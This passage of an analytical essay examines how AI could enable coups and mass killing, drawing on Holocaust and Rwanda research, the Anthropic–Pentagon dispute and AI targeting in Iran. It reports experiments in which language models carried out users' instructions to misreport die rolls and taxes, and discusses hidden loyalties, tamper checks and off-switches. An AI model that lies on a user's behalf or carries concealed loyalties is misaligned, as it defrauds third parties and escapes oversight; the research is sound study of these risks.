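Replacing officials needs the least new technology. It would also attract the least attention, because governments have ordinary reasons to want cheaper administration. Replacing soldiers is further off. Ukraine's ground robots, for example, mostly carry supplies.

A few robotic battalions might be enough to create a danger of a coup, even if the rest of the army were human. Plotters would still have to deter the human battalions from fighting back, as plotters always have. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", but its scenarios only show how a coup could happen, and can't be used to calculate how likely one is.

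### How people and AI agents follow dishonest instructions

All of this assumes that machines would obey orders that people would refuse. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested a mild version of that assumption in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

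In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

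A second experiment with 801 people gave nearly the same results. People cheated most when they could get the program to cheat without telling it how. A commander who tells an AI system to restore order by morning is in a similar position to the people with the dial, and never has to say "shoot them". Xu's reported objection in Beijing shows why this matters, because a written order would have made someone responsible.

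Köbis and colleagues then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, some for a human agent and some for a machine. Another 975 people played the human agents and earned money for following the instructions. The machines were the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the instructions called for as much cheating as possible, Llama complied 79 percent of the time and the other three 98 percent.

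The experimenters also swapped the instructions, in case people had written more bluntly to machines than to other people. The models still cheated when given instructions written for people, and many people still refused instructions written for machines.

A tax game gave a similar result. Players earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, people fully carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat completely. The models carried out about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. The tests that compared all four models used only 55 such instructions for the die game and 76 for the tax game, so small differences between models mean little.

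Warnings reduced the cheating. Telling a model that it was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances" reduced it more than reminding the model that dishonesty violates fairness. The explicit prohibition worked best at the end of the user's instructions, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it there. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded best to the warnings.

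The newest models in the experiments date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current models. That the newer models tested responded poorly to warnings also doesn't prove that their successors respond even worse. Developers have had two more years to train models to refuse, but also to complete long tasks without objecting.

Lying about a die for a few cents is far less serious than taking part in a massacre. Companies also train models specifically to refuse help with violence, so a model that lies about a die might still refuse to plan a killing. But an army can buy a model without those restrictions, and the software that steers a drone towards a vehicle may be unable to refuse anything.

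The human results don't transfer easily either. People in these experiments lost a small payment if they refused, while a soldier may go to prison. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 people obeyed orders to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and ordinary people have taken part in genocides. The experiments of Köbis and colleagues are good evidence that machines lack people's reluctance unless someone builds in a substitute, but they don't show how often soldiers or military AI would refuse to kill.

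### Training AI to refuse unlawful orders

Developers could build in a substitute for human refusal by training AI to obey the law even when its user orders otherwise, an approach known as law-following AI. Forethought recommends it for military and government systems. An AI system would have no career to lose by refusing to join a coup, and every copy could refuse together, which frightened soldiers find very hard to do.

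Copies of the same model could also all obey together. Suppose a coup needs ten battalions and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If all ten use the same model, and there is a 10 percent chance that its training makes it refuse the order, the chance of any refusal is only 10 percent. Human battalions aren't fully independent either, but they differ enough that a plotter can seldom be sure all of them will obey. With a model, a plotter could privately test thousands of versions of an order until it obeyed one.

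The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow and the 1989 crackdown in Beijing show how hard it would be to define an unlawful order. The Soviet vice-president signed a decree taking over Gorbachev's powers on the grounds that Gorbachev was ill, so a law-following robot would have had to find out whether he really was. In Beijing, the government had declared martial law. A robot that obeyed Chinese law as the government interpreted it would probably have advanced on Tiananmen Square.

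Forethought considers several ways to settle such cases. A model could follow the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, but that would give those people great power. It could predict how a court would rule, but a corrupt court could take advantage of that. Or it could interpret the rules itself, but it might then exploit an unnoticed loophole. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't choose between these options and mainly recommend testing models on an enormous number of unusual cases.

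A simpler proposal, described as more speculative, is to forbid AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. If citizens rebelled, only human soldiers could fire on them, and those soldiers could still refuse. A ban on a single act is easier to test than a general duty to obey the law. In the die game, the explicit prohibition also worked better than the appeal to fairness.

Someone who controls a model could retrain it to ignore any such rule. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve changes, and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code calculated from all its numbers, in several safe places. If anyone altered the model, its code would no longer match the stored one, but someone with the authority to act would still have to check.

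### Independent suppliers and indispensable technicians

Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several companies. If a coup needed systems from three suppliers, and each system had an independent 10 percent chance of containing a hidden loyalty to the same plotter, the chance that all three did would be 0.1 percent. If all three systems were built on the same underlying model, the chance could be as high as 10 percent.

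Having several suppliers helps protect a government from a disloyal company, but it does much less to protect the public from a disloyal government, because a ruler who can choose among three companies can drop the one whose model refuses. Köbis and colleagues saw something similar when they let people choose agents based on the agents' past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

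Technicians would remain necessary for some time, because drones need repairs and data centres need electricity and replacement parts. But a coup can be over in three days, while robots may run for weeks without maintenance. A technicians' strike would therefore be a greater threat to a new dictatorship than to the coup that created it, unless the technicians could shut the machines down at once.

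Forethought proposes a human-controlled off-switch for military AI that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. Whoever held the switch could stop a coup, but could also disable the army during an invasion. Requiring several officials to use it together would reduce that danger but make the switch slower to use.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a supplier can act as a check. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. After months of negotiations failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, under two laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds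 Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the second designation, as the majority read it, requires only a reasonable concern about risk and no bad motive.

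The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use. The court's majority accepted that a model might stop cooperating during an operation and that people might die as a result. It also thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design", according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

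Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

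Anthropic's refusal was a partial check. It kept Claude from being used for those purposes and forced the government to defend its position publicly in court, a hearing that soldiers who refuse an order seldom get. But the Pentagon can buy from other companies, so the refusal cannot prevent it from building autonomous weapons. Forethought had argued in 2025 that restrictions in contracts would be hard to remove because a government cannot change a supplier's terms on its own, but the Pentagon could exclude the supplier instead.

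Many people think a private company should not have this power. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) argues that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company that could disable an army's software would also be dangerous. The court majority's fear of a secretly altered Claude closely resembles Forethought's warning about hidden loyalties.

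This objection is much stronger against a company that keeps control of its product after selling it than against one that states its limits before the sale. A government can buy elsewhere if it knows the limits in advance, but not if it discovers them in battle. Blacklisting is also a harsher response than declining to buy, and it may discourage other suppliers from setting any limits.

Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing a law on when the military may use autonomous weapons or monitor Americans with AI. The law would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and it would have the democratic authority that a company's terms of use lack. Enforcing it would still depend on people who could see what the systems were doing and were willing to report violations, which is why Forethought recommends legal protection for whistleblowers.

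## How many participants the mass killing of civilians takes

Soldiers who refuse orders have sometimes saved protesters, but they have rarely stopped a government determined to exterminate a group. Such governments have usually found enough people to do the killing and many more to do the supporting work. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, using railways and gas chambers as well as rifles. In Rwanda in 1994, most killers used machetes, clubs and other simple weapons. Both genocides depended far more on organisation and large numbers of people than on advanced machinery.

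### Clerks, trains and firing squads in the Holocaust

*The Destruction of the European Jews* (Hilberg, 1961) describes the Holocaust as a sequence of administrative steps. Officials first defined who was a Jew, starting with a civil service rule in 1933. They then took away Jews' jobs and property, forced many into ghettos, and finally shot them or sent them to killing centres. Each step made the next easier, because the state could more quickly deport people it had already registered and gathered in one place.

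Much of the work of the Nazi deportations was ordinary office and transport work. Facing History & Ourselves' *The "Special Trains"* notes that the deportations involved thousands of civilians, including policemen, accountants, clerks and managers. On a typical day in 1941 or 1942, the German railways ran about 30,000 trains, of which about two carried deportees.

The killing machinery was also fairly simple. The first gas chambers at Birkenau, part of the Auschwitz camp, were two converted farmhouses. The poison, Zyklon B, was a commercial pesticide for fumigating buildings and ships. It went bad within three months, so the camp relied on regular deliveries.

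The Germans made their victims do some of the work. In occupied Poland, a decree of November 1939 required every Jewish community to set up a council, which later had to recruit forced labourers. Officials kept a record of each labourer's family, who served as hostages, so the labour camps needed few guards. Many council leaders hoped to save some of their people by cooperating. The historian Raul Hilberg criticised these leaders, but other historians think he judged them too harshly, given how little choice they had.

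Shortages of people and transport sometimes slowed the killing. In August 1941 Romanian troops drove thousands of Jews across the Dniester river towards Einsatzgruppe D, a German unit of 600 men that was shooting Jews in southern Ukraine. The Germans feared that more than half a million people might follow. They forced many back and persuaded the Romanians to hold the Jews in camps for the time being. Romania's leader, Ion Antonescu, did not wait and had his own forces deport and kill them.

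In late 1944, the Germans could no longer get trains in Budapest, so they and their Hungarian allies marched about 30,000 Jews towards Austria. Hungary's new leader stopped the marches because so many women were dying. About 160,000 Jews were still in the city, and most survived.

Nobody has an exact count of the perpetrators of the Holocaust. In *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen says that more than 100,000 Germans took part, and probably far more. The German office that investigates Nazi crimes had catalogued more than 333,000 people, not all of them German, who served in camps, ghettos, execution squads and similar institutions.

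### Counting the killers in Rwanda

Over about 100 days from April 1994, Hutu soldiers, militiamen and civilians killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A Rwandan government study, which nobody has been able to verify, attributed 38 percent of the deaths to machetes, 17 percent to clubs and 15 percent to firearms.

Estimates of the number of killers in the 1994 Rwandan genocide once ranged from about 25,000 to three million. The higher figure would have included every Hutu adult. Human Rights Watch explains that nobody can work out the number of killers from the number of dead, because a soldier with a machine gun might kill hundreds of people, while a group with clubs might kill one person together.

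Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, started from the size of the groups instead. Straus interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and received a sentence, choosing them at random where possible. On average, their attacks had included 22 people from each cellule, the smallest unit of local government. Straus estimated that the genocide reached 5,852 cellules:

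22 × 5,852 ≈ 129,000 people

Different people took part on different days, so Straus raised the figure to between 30 and 35 per cellule. He also added 10,000 soldiers and militiamen, and reduced the total to account for areas with few attacks. His final estimate is 175,000 to 210,000 participants, or 14 to 17 percent of active Hutu men.

Straus used his judgement to raise the figure from 22 to between 30 and 35, which makes a large difference to the total. The sample also left out most of the worst killers, many of whom had died or fled to Congo. The true number may be higher, since local courts later recorded roughly half a million people accused of violence, though accusations are not proof and some were false.

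Straus thinks a small minority of participants probably did most of the killing. The prisoners he interviewed admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 of 200,000 participants killed at that rate, they killed about 126,000 people, a quarter of an assumed total of 500,000. The other 20,000, mostly soldiers, militiamen and especially eager civilians, would then have killed nearly 19 people each. These numbers are only illustrative, and the prisoners had reasons to understate what they had done.

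The rest still contributed by guarding roadblocks and searching houses and fields. Much of what this larger group supplied was local knowledge, which let them recognise neighbours whom a soldier from elsewhere could not have identified. Only one of the prisoners said he had attacked alone.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The best-known study of how ordinary people become killers concerns a battalion of about 500 German policemen in occupied Poland. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning 1991) draws on the interrogations of 210 former members. Most of the men were working class and from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, so they had grown up before the Nazis took power. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi party.

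On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp ordered his men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 to round up the 1,800 Jews in the village of Józefów, keep the young men for forced labour and shoot everyone else. Trapp was close to tears, and offered to excuse any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and then ten or twelve more. Later, others asked for different duties, hid among the trucks or gave up after their first shots. By dusk the rest had killed about 1,500 people.

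In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 percent of the battalion did not become killers. They suffered little for it. One lieutenant who openly objected went back to Hamburg and was later promoted. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion, and a vengeful officer assigned a third to serve on a firing squad. Browning also notes that in 45 years of trials, no defendant had been able to document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

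Browning thinks conformity was the most important reason most of the men took part. The battalion had to kill the Jews of Józefów even if some men refused, so anyone who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. He also risked isolation from them in a hostile country. Most of those who refused therefore said they were too weak to shoot, which avoided accusing the others of doing wrong. Career ambitions, the war and years of racist propaganda made it easier to go along.

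These refusals did not save the village. When the shooting went too slowly, the officers sent more men to the forest. In later operations the battalion mostly surrounded ghettos and forced people onto trains, while auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps did much of the most brutal work. A commander who can bring in substitutes can excuse a fifth of the men and still carry out the killing.

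### Goldhagen's explanation

Goldhagen read many of the same records and concluded that the men killed because they thought it was right. He argues that by the early twentieth century most Germans believed Jews were so dangerous that Germany had to get rid of them, and that the Nazis turned this belief into a policy of murder. He says conformity cannot explain why killers volunteered, tortured their victims or ordered copies of photographs to keep.

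Goldhagen's most striking example is a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's aides told the guards to stop killing Jews. Goldhagen reports that during the three-week march the guards killed 275 of 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 other prisoners.

That is good evidence that hatred drove those guards, but it does not show that most Germans felt the same way. Many historians objected that Goldhagen ignored the variety of German opinion. German antisemitism also can't explain why Romanian soldiers killed at least 4,000 Jews in the city of Iași in June 1941. Browning accepts that propaganda made the victims seem less human, but the policemen said almost nothing about antisemitism. Their interrogators rarely asked about it, and the policemen had a legal reason to keep quiet, because evidence of racial hatred could support a murder charge.

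Automation would remove a much greater obstacle to mass killing if Goldhagen is right than if Browning is. Goldhagen's account implies that a government can find enough killers only where hatred is already widespread, and it would not need that hatred if it used machines. If Browning is right, a government can already find enough killers in almost any society.

### Bauman on distance and division of labour

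In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman blamed modern organisation more than hatred. He argued that bureaucracy made mass murder possible by separating people from the results of their work. A clerk who scheduled a train to Treblinka saw only a timetable, and because his superiors judged him by its accuracy, he focused on doing the job well instead of asking whether anyone should do it.

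*Raul Hilberg on Death Trains* discusses one such timetable, which a railway office in Kraków had marked "only for internal use," a very low level of secrecy. Variations on Milgram's obedience experiment also support Bauman. About two-thirds of participants gave the most extreme shocks when they could only hear the victim, 40 percent did when they could also see him, and 30 percent did when they had to force his hand onto an electric plate. When someone else gave the shocks and the participant only helped, almost everyone went along.

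Historians have objected that much of the Holocaust looked nothing like office work. Germans and their allies shot roughly two million Jews, often at close range. Browning points out that distance from the victims cannot explain the massacre at Józefów, where the killers' uniforms were soaked in blood. Michael Wildt, who studied the leaders of the Nazi security police, found that many were committed ideologues who moved between desks in Berlin and killing units in the east and understood the results of their work.

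People can commit mass murder face to face, as many did in Rwanda, but distance makes taking part easier. After Józefów, the men of Battalion 101 felt little responsibility for the people they put on trains, because others would do the killing out of sight. AI could extend this effect to far more people, since an engineer who improves a record-matching system may not know that anyone is using it to find victims.

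### Punched cards and the lists of Jews

The Nazis had an early form of data processing. Clerks punched each person's answers into a card as holes, and machines sorted and counted the cards. IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, supplied these machines for the censuses of 1933 and 1939. The 1939 census asked about the religion of people's grandparents.

In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM's punched-card machines greatly increased the speed and scale of the persecution. He compared the Netherlands, which had excellent population records and lost about three-quarters of its Jews, with France, which lost about a quarter. The French official in charge of punched cards, René Carmille, belonged to the resistance and delayed work on identifying Jews.

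Critics replied that police and local officials drew up most deportation lists by hand from residence registers and Jewish community records. France also had more places to hide, and its government became reluctant to hand over French citizens. In the occupied Soviet Union, killing units often just ordered Jews to assemble. The camps used punched cards to allocate prisoners' labour, but the guards at Auschwitz never registered most of the people they sent straight to the gas chambers.

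Even Edwin Black, who documented IBM's role in the Holocaust, wrote that the genocide would have gone ahead without the company. IBM's punched-card machines probably helped the Nazis more with counting people and managing forced labour than with finding victims. The machines could only sort information that somebody had already collected and punched in. Current AI can also infer a person's religion or politics from names, contacts and messages, so the punched-card case may understate what AI could do.

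### Which tasks AI could take over

Machines have not done all these jobs in any well-documented genocide, and Israel's use of AI in Gaza concerns only the choice of targets. The following judgements are therefore inferred from past cases and from what current systems can do.

AI would probably make the most difference to compiling lists. The police in Xinjiang already receive names from software, and a government could use similar systems to find members of a minority within days. This would remove a source of delay. The government would also no longer need informers, or officials like Carmille who could sabotage the work. In March 1943 the Dutch resistance attacked Amsterdam's population registry but destroyed only about 15 percent of the records. A database with copies in several places would be harder still to sabotage.

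Automating cognitive work would change deportation less. Software could schedule trains and assign guards, replacing some clerks who might otherwise have become witnesses. But it could not have supplied the trains that were lacking in Budapest. Someone also has to force families out of their homes, and Ukraine's ground robots, which mostly carry supplies, cannot do that.

Language models could write endless propaganda for potential killers, but evidence from Rwanda suggests that in-person contact matters more. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the extremist radio station RTLM with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 10 percent of participation in the violence to the broadcasts. Rogall studied soldiers and militiamen who travelled to villages to recruit civilians. Rain made some villages harder to reach, and Rogall used this to estimate that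 each additional armed man led about seven more civilians to take part. AI would matter more if machines did the killing, because the organisers would then have fewer people to persuade.

Killing with machines would remove both open refusal and quiet acts of mercy. Browning found many accounts of policemen who would not shoot infants or people trying to hide, at least when nobody was watching. A drone's operators could watch everything it did. A lack of weapons has seldom limited mass killing, however. In Rwanda the killers needed little more than farm tools, so autonomous weapons would do less to increase a government's ability to kill unarmed people than to reduce the number of participants it needs.

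Fewer participants would also mean fewer witnesses. Most of what historians know about Józefów comes from the men who were there, and Straus's estimate starts from what perpetrators said about the size of their groups. Hiding the evidence once took even more people. From 1942 the Nazis forced prisoners to dig up mass graves and burn the bodies, and some of the prisoners escaped and testified.

Automated systems would record far more about a mass killing than human participants have, including who approved each action. Nazi officials often avoided mentioning killing in their orders, but officials in Berlin distributed some reports from the killing units in nearly 50 copies, and prosecutors later used them. Whoever controlled the automated systems could delete or falsify the records, though, and there might be no witnesses left to contradict them.

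### Satellites, recordings and forecasts

Outside observers can automate their work too. When the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher in October 2025, few journalists could get in. Within days, Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab published satellite images showing reddish stains on the ground and clusters of objects the size of human bodies. Later images showed disturbed earth and signs that the killers were disposing of the bodies.

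Software can search satellite images for burned villages or new graves over areas too large for analysts to check. It cannot detect killings under trees or indoors, and in Rwanda many of the largest massacres took place inside churches and schools. People also still have to establish who did what.

Phones have also produced a great deal of evidence, much of it from perpetrators. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based largely on videos of executions posted on social media. Software can sort through millions of such recordings, but it can also remove them. In 2017 YouTube's system for detecting extremist material took down many videos that Syrians had posted to document attacks.

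New mass killings are hard to forecast because they are rare. Benjamin Goldsmith and colleagues tested a statistical model on the years 1988 to 2003, using only data from before each year it predicted. It flagged 91 percent of the cases in which a genocide or political mass killing began, and correctly cleared 79 percent of the others. With about 150 countries, it would raise about 30 false alarms a year, while only 11 such killings began in the whole 16 years.

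Ranking countries by risk works better than issuing alarms. Six of those 11 cases were among the 5 percent of countries the model ranked highest that year. The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, publishes a similar list every year. In its tests on past data, about two-thirds of countries that later had a new mass killing had been among the 30 at highest risk. Such a list can help diplomats decide where to pay attention, but they can't use it to predict when the killing will start.

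Even an accurate and specific warning may not lead anyone to act. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of United Nations peacekeepers in Rwanda, reported that an informant had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize a militia's weapons, but UN headquarters told him not to. The genocide began three months later.

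## Choosing targets with AI: Gaza, Somalia and Iran

Armies sometimes kill civilians on purpose, but they also kill them by mistake, or knowingly as a side effect of attacking someone else. How often they do so depends heavily on how they choose targets. The United States and Israel have used AI to speed up this choice, mostly through decision-support systems, which recommend targets for people to approve. Their recent wars provide evidence of how effective human approval is as a safeguard when machines do most of the preceding work.

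### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to military intelligence. Google worked on it but withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System now puts Maven's results and many other kinds of information on a single map. CSIS estimates that the system has about 80,000 users. According to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, a technology officer at US Central Command said in February 2024 that Maven had helped identify targets for US strikes in Iraq and Syria that month.

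Suppose a missile launcher drives out of a shed. The system collects data on the area from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering such data and 3 percent analysing it.

Computer-vision models, which have learned from labelled pictures to recognise objects, then search the images. When a model finds the launcher, a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or corrects the label. Staff still have to decide whether the launcher is hostile, whether attacking it would be lawful, and how urgent it is compared with everything else on the list.

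An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit the launcher, based on distance, fuel and the time each would need. The user compares the options and sends a request up the chain of command. Once a commander approves it, the user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through a drone's camera. Analysts then store their assessment of the damage in the system. A Pentagon official said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving the information from one to the next.

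Language models were added later to answer questions about documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase, though outsiders cannot check either number. Anthropic's Claude did this work during the war in Iran, while Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed the terms of its use.

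A launcher is easy to recognize on camera by its appearance, but footage is much less help in deciding what a building is for or whether a man belongs to a militia. To decide those questions, armies rely on records that someone compiled earlier.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for the labour that Maven saves comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, using about 20 people, matched the performance of the American team that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That team had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

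Probasco does not explain how the corps measured performance for this comparison. The general who championed the project judged it by targeting efficiency, so "matched" probably means that the small team processed targets about as quickly as the large one. It does not mean that the small team was equally good at telling a barracks from a school, or that 20 people could have run the air war of 2003. The exercises started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets that had no civilians among them.

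The figure of 20 also leaves out people who supported the work from elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and soldiers turned to the companies' programmers when, for example, a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate. Still, even a tenfold reduction in staff would be very large. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions not to strike.

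The table shows how much human work would be available for each target if a team did nothing but review targets, without rest. These figures are calculated and do not describe any real operation.

| People | Targets | Time allowed | Human work per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 20 | 1,000 | 24 hours | about 29 minutes |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1 hour | 72 seconds |

If each of the 20 people worked an eight-hour shift, the 29 minutes would fall to less than ten. But a team without Maven would spend many of its 48 hours gathering data, so the loss of scrutiny is smaller than the drop from 48 hours to 29 minutes suggests. An army could also use some of the time it saves for checking. Giving each of the 1,000 targets two hours of scrutiny would take 250 people working eight-hour shifts, an eighth of the staff used in 2003.

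### The air war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons.

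The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 11 March American forces had hit 5,500 targets and Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on another 3,400. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the number of targets after a month at 13,000. That is an average of about 430 a day, less than half the pace of the first day.

In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. The war continued. In June, Turse (2026) had concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that the United States had achieved none of its stated goals. By late November the war still had no decisive result. Iran, now under Khamenei's son, was attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that still risked the Strait of Hormuz.

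The number of targets an air force hits measures its effort, but whether that effort wins the war depends on what the enemy does next. A target list contains only things that analysts know about and bombs can destroy, so it cannot include Iran's willingness to keep fighting or the launchers that Iran will build next month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

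They had done so before they had AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's shortage of targets with remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts Iran as another failure of strategic air power.

Nobody knows how the war would have gone without Maven, so this doesn't prove that it worked badly. Its speed may well have helped on the first day, before Iranian commanders could scatter. But choosing targets was evidently not the bottleneck. If a war's aims are unclear or can't be achieved by bombing, finding targets ten times faster mainly means that an army runs out of them sooner. This is roughly what one would expect from Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about the value of human judgement.

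### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was one of the first day's targets. It stood on land that had been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Hundreds of pupils were inside when the bombing of Tehran began, and teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, according to AP (2026). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds before many of the parents could get there.

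Estimates of the death toll differ. By that evening, doctors at the local hospital thought they had at least 108 bodies and that this count was too low. Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175 in March. Later American reports range from just over 150 to nearly 200, and most include 120 children or slightly more among the dead. There may never be an exact count, because bodies arrived at the hospital in pieces and Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out.

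The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its findings. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who spoke anonymously, especially to Bloomberg, which published an investigation in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carries Bloomberg's account, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it in detail. The officials described a series of small failures, any of which someone could have caught.

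The first dates back years. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that this database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. It also contains the no-strike lists, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several more times after 2019, but nobody changed the entry, which still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

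Reports disagree about which images the planners used. The New York Times said the imagery was seven years old. CNN described a 2013 image in which the school and the base looked like one compound, according to Reason's *As U.S. Starts 'New' Iran War, Lawmakers Want Answers* (2026). If the imagery was seven years old, it was newer than the walls and the football pitch, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. CNN also reported that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated intelligence to save time.

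The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, so planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. The wrong entry went into Maven with the rest, and Maven listed the school as a recommended target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that their confidence in the classification stayed high at each stage.

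A specialist in protecting civilians might have been more suspicious, but none looked at the school, and no rule required it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for this work by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. American doctrine also lets commanders choose whether to use vetting, an extra check on the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command did so in this case, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

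Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven. These people had expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, though it is uncertain why. According to NDTV, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting errors in it, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject the target.

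In March, other officials had told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, as Gizmodo reported, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the disaster to human error. These reports are compatible with Bloomberg's. People misclassified the building, failed to correct the entry and approved the strike, and nothing published so far indicates that software chose the school on its own. Maven processed a very long list quickly and passed the old mistake along, and it seems to have given some of its users the impression that a person or the software had checked the list.

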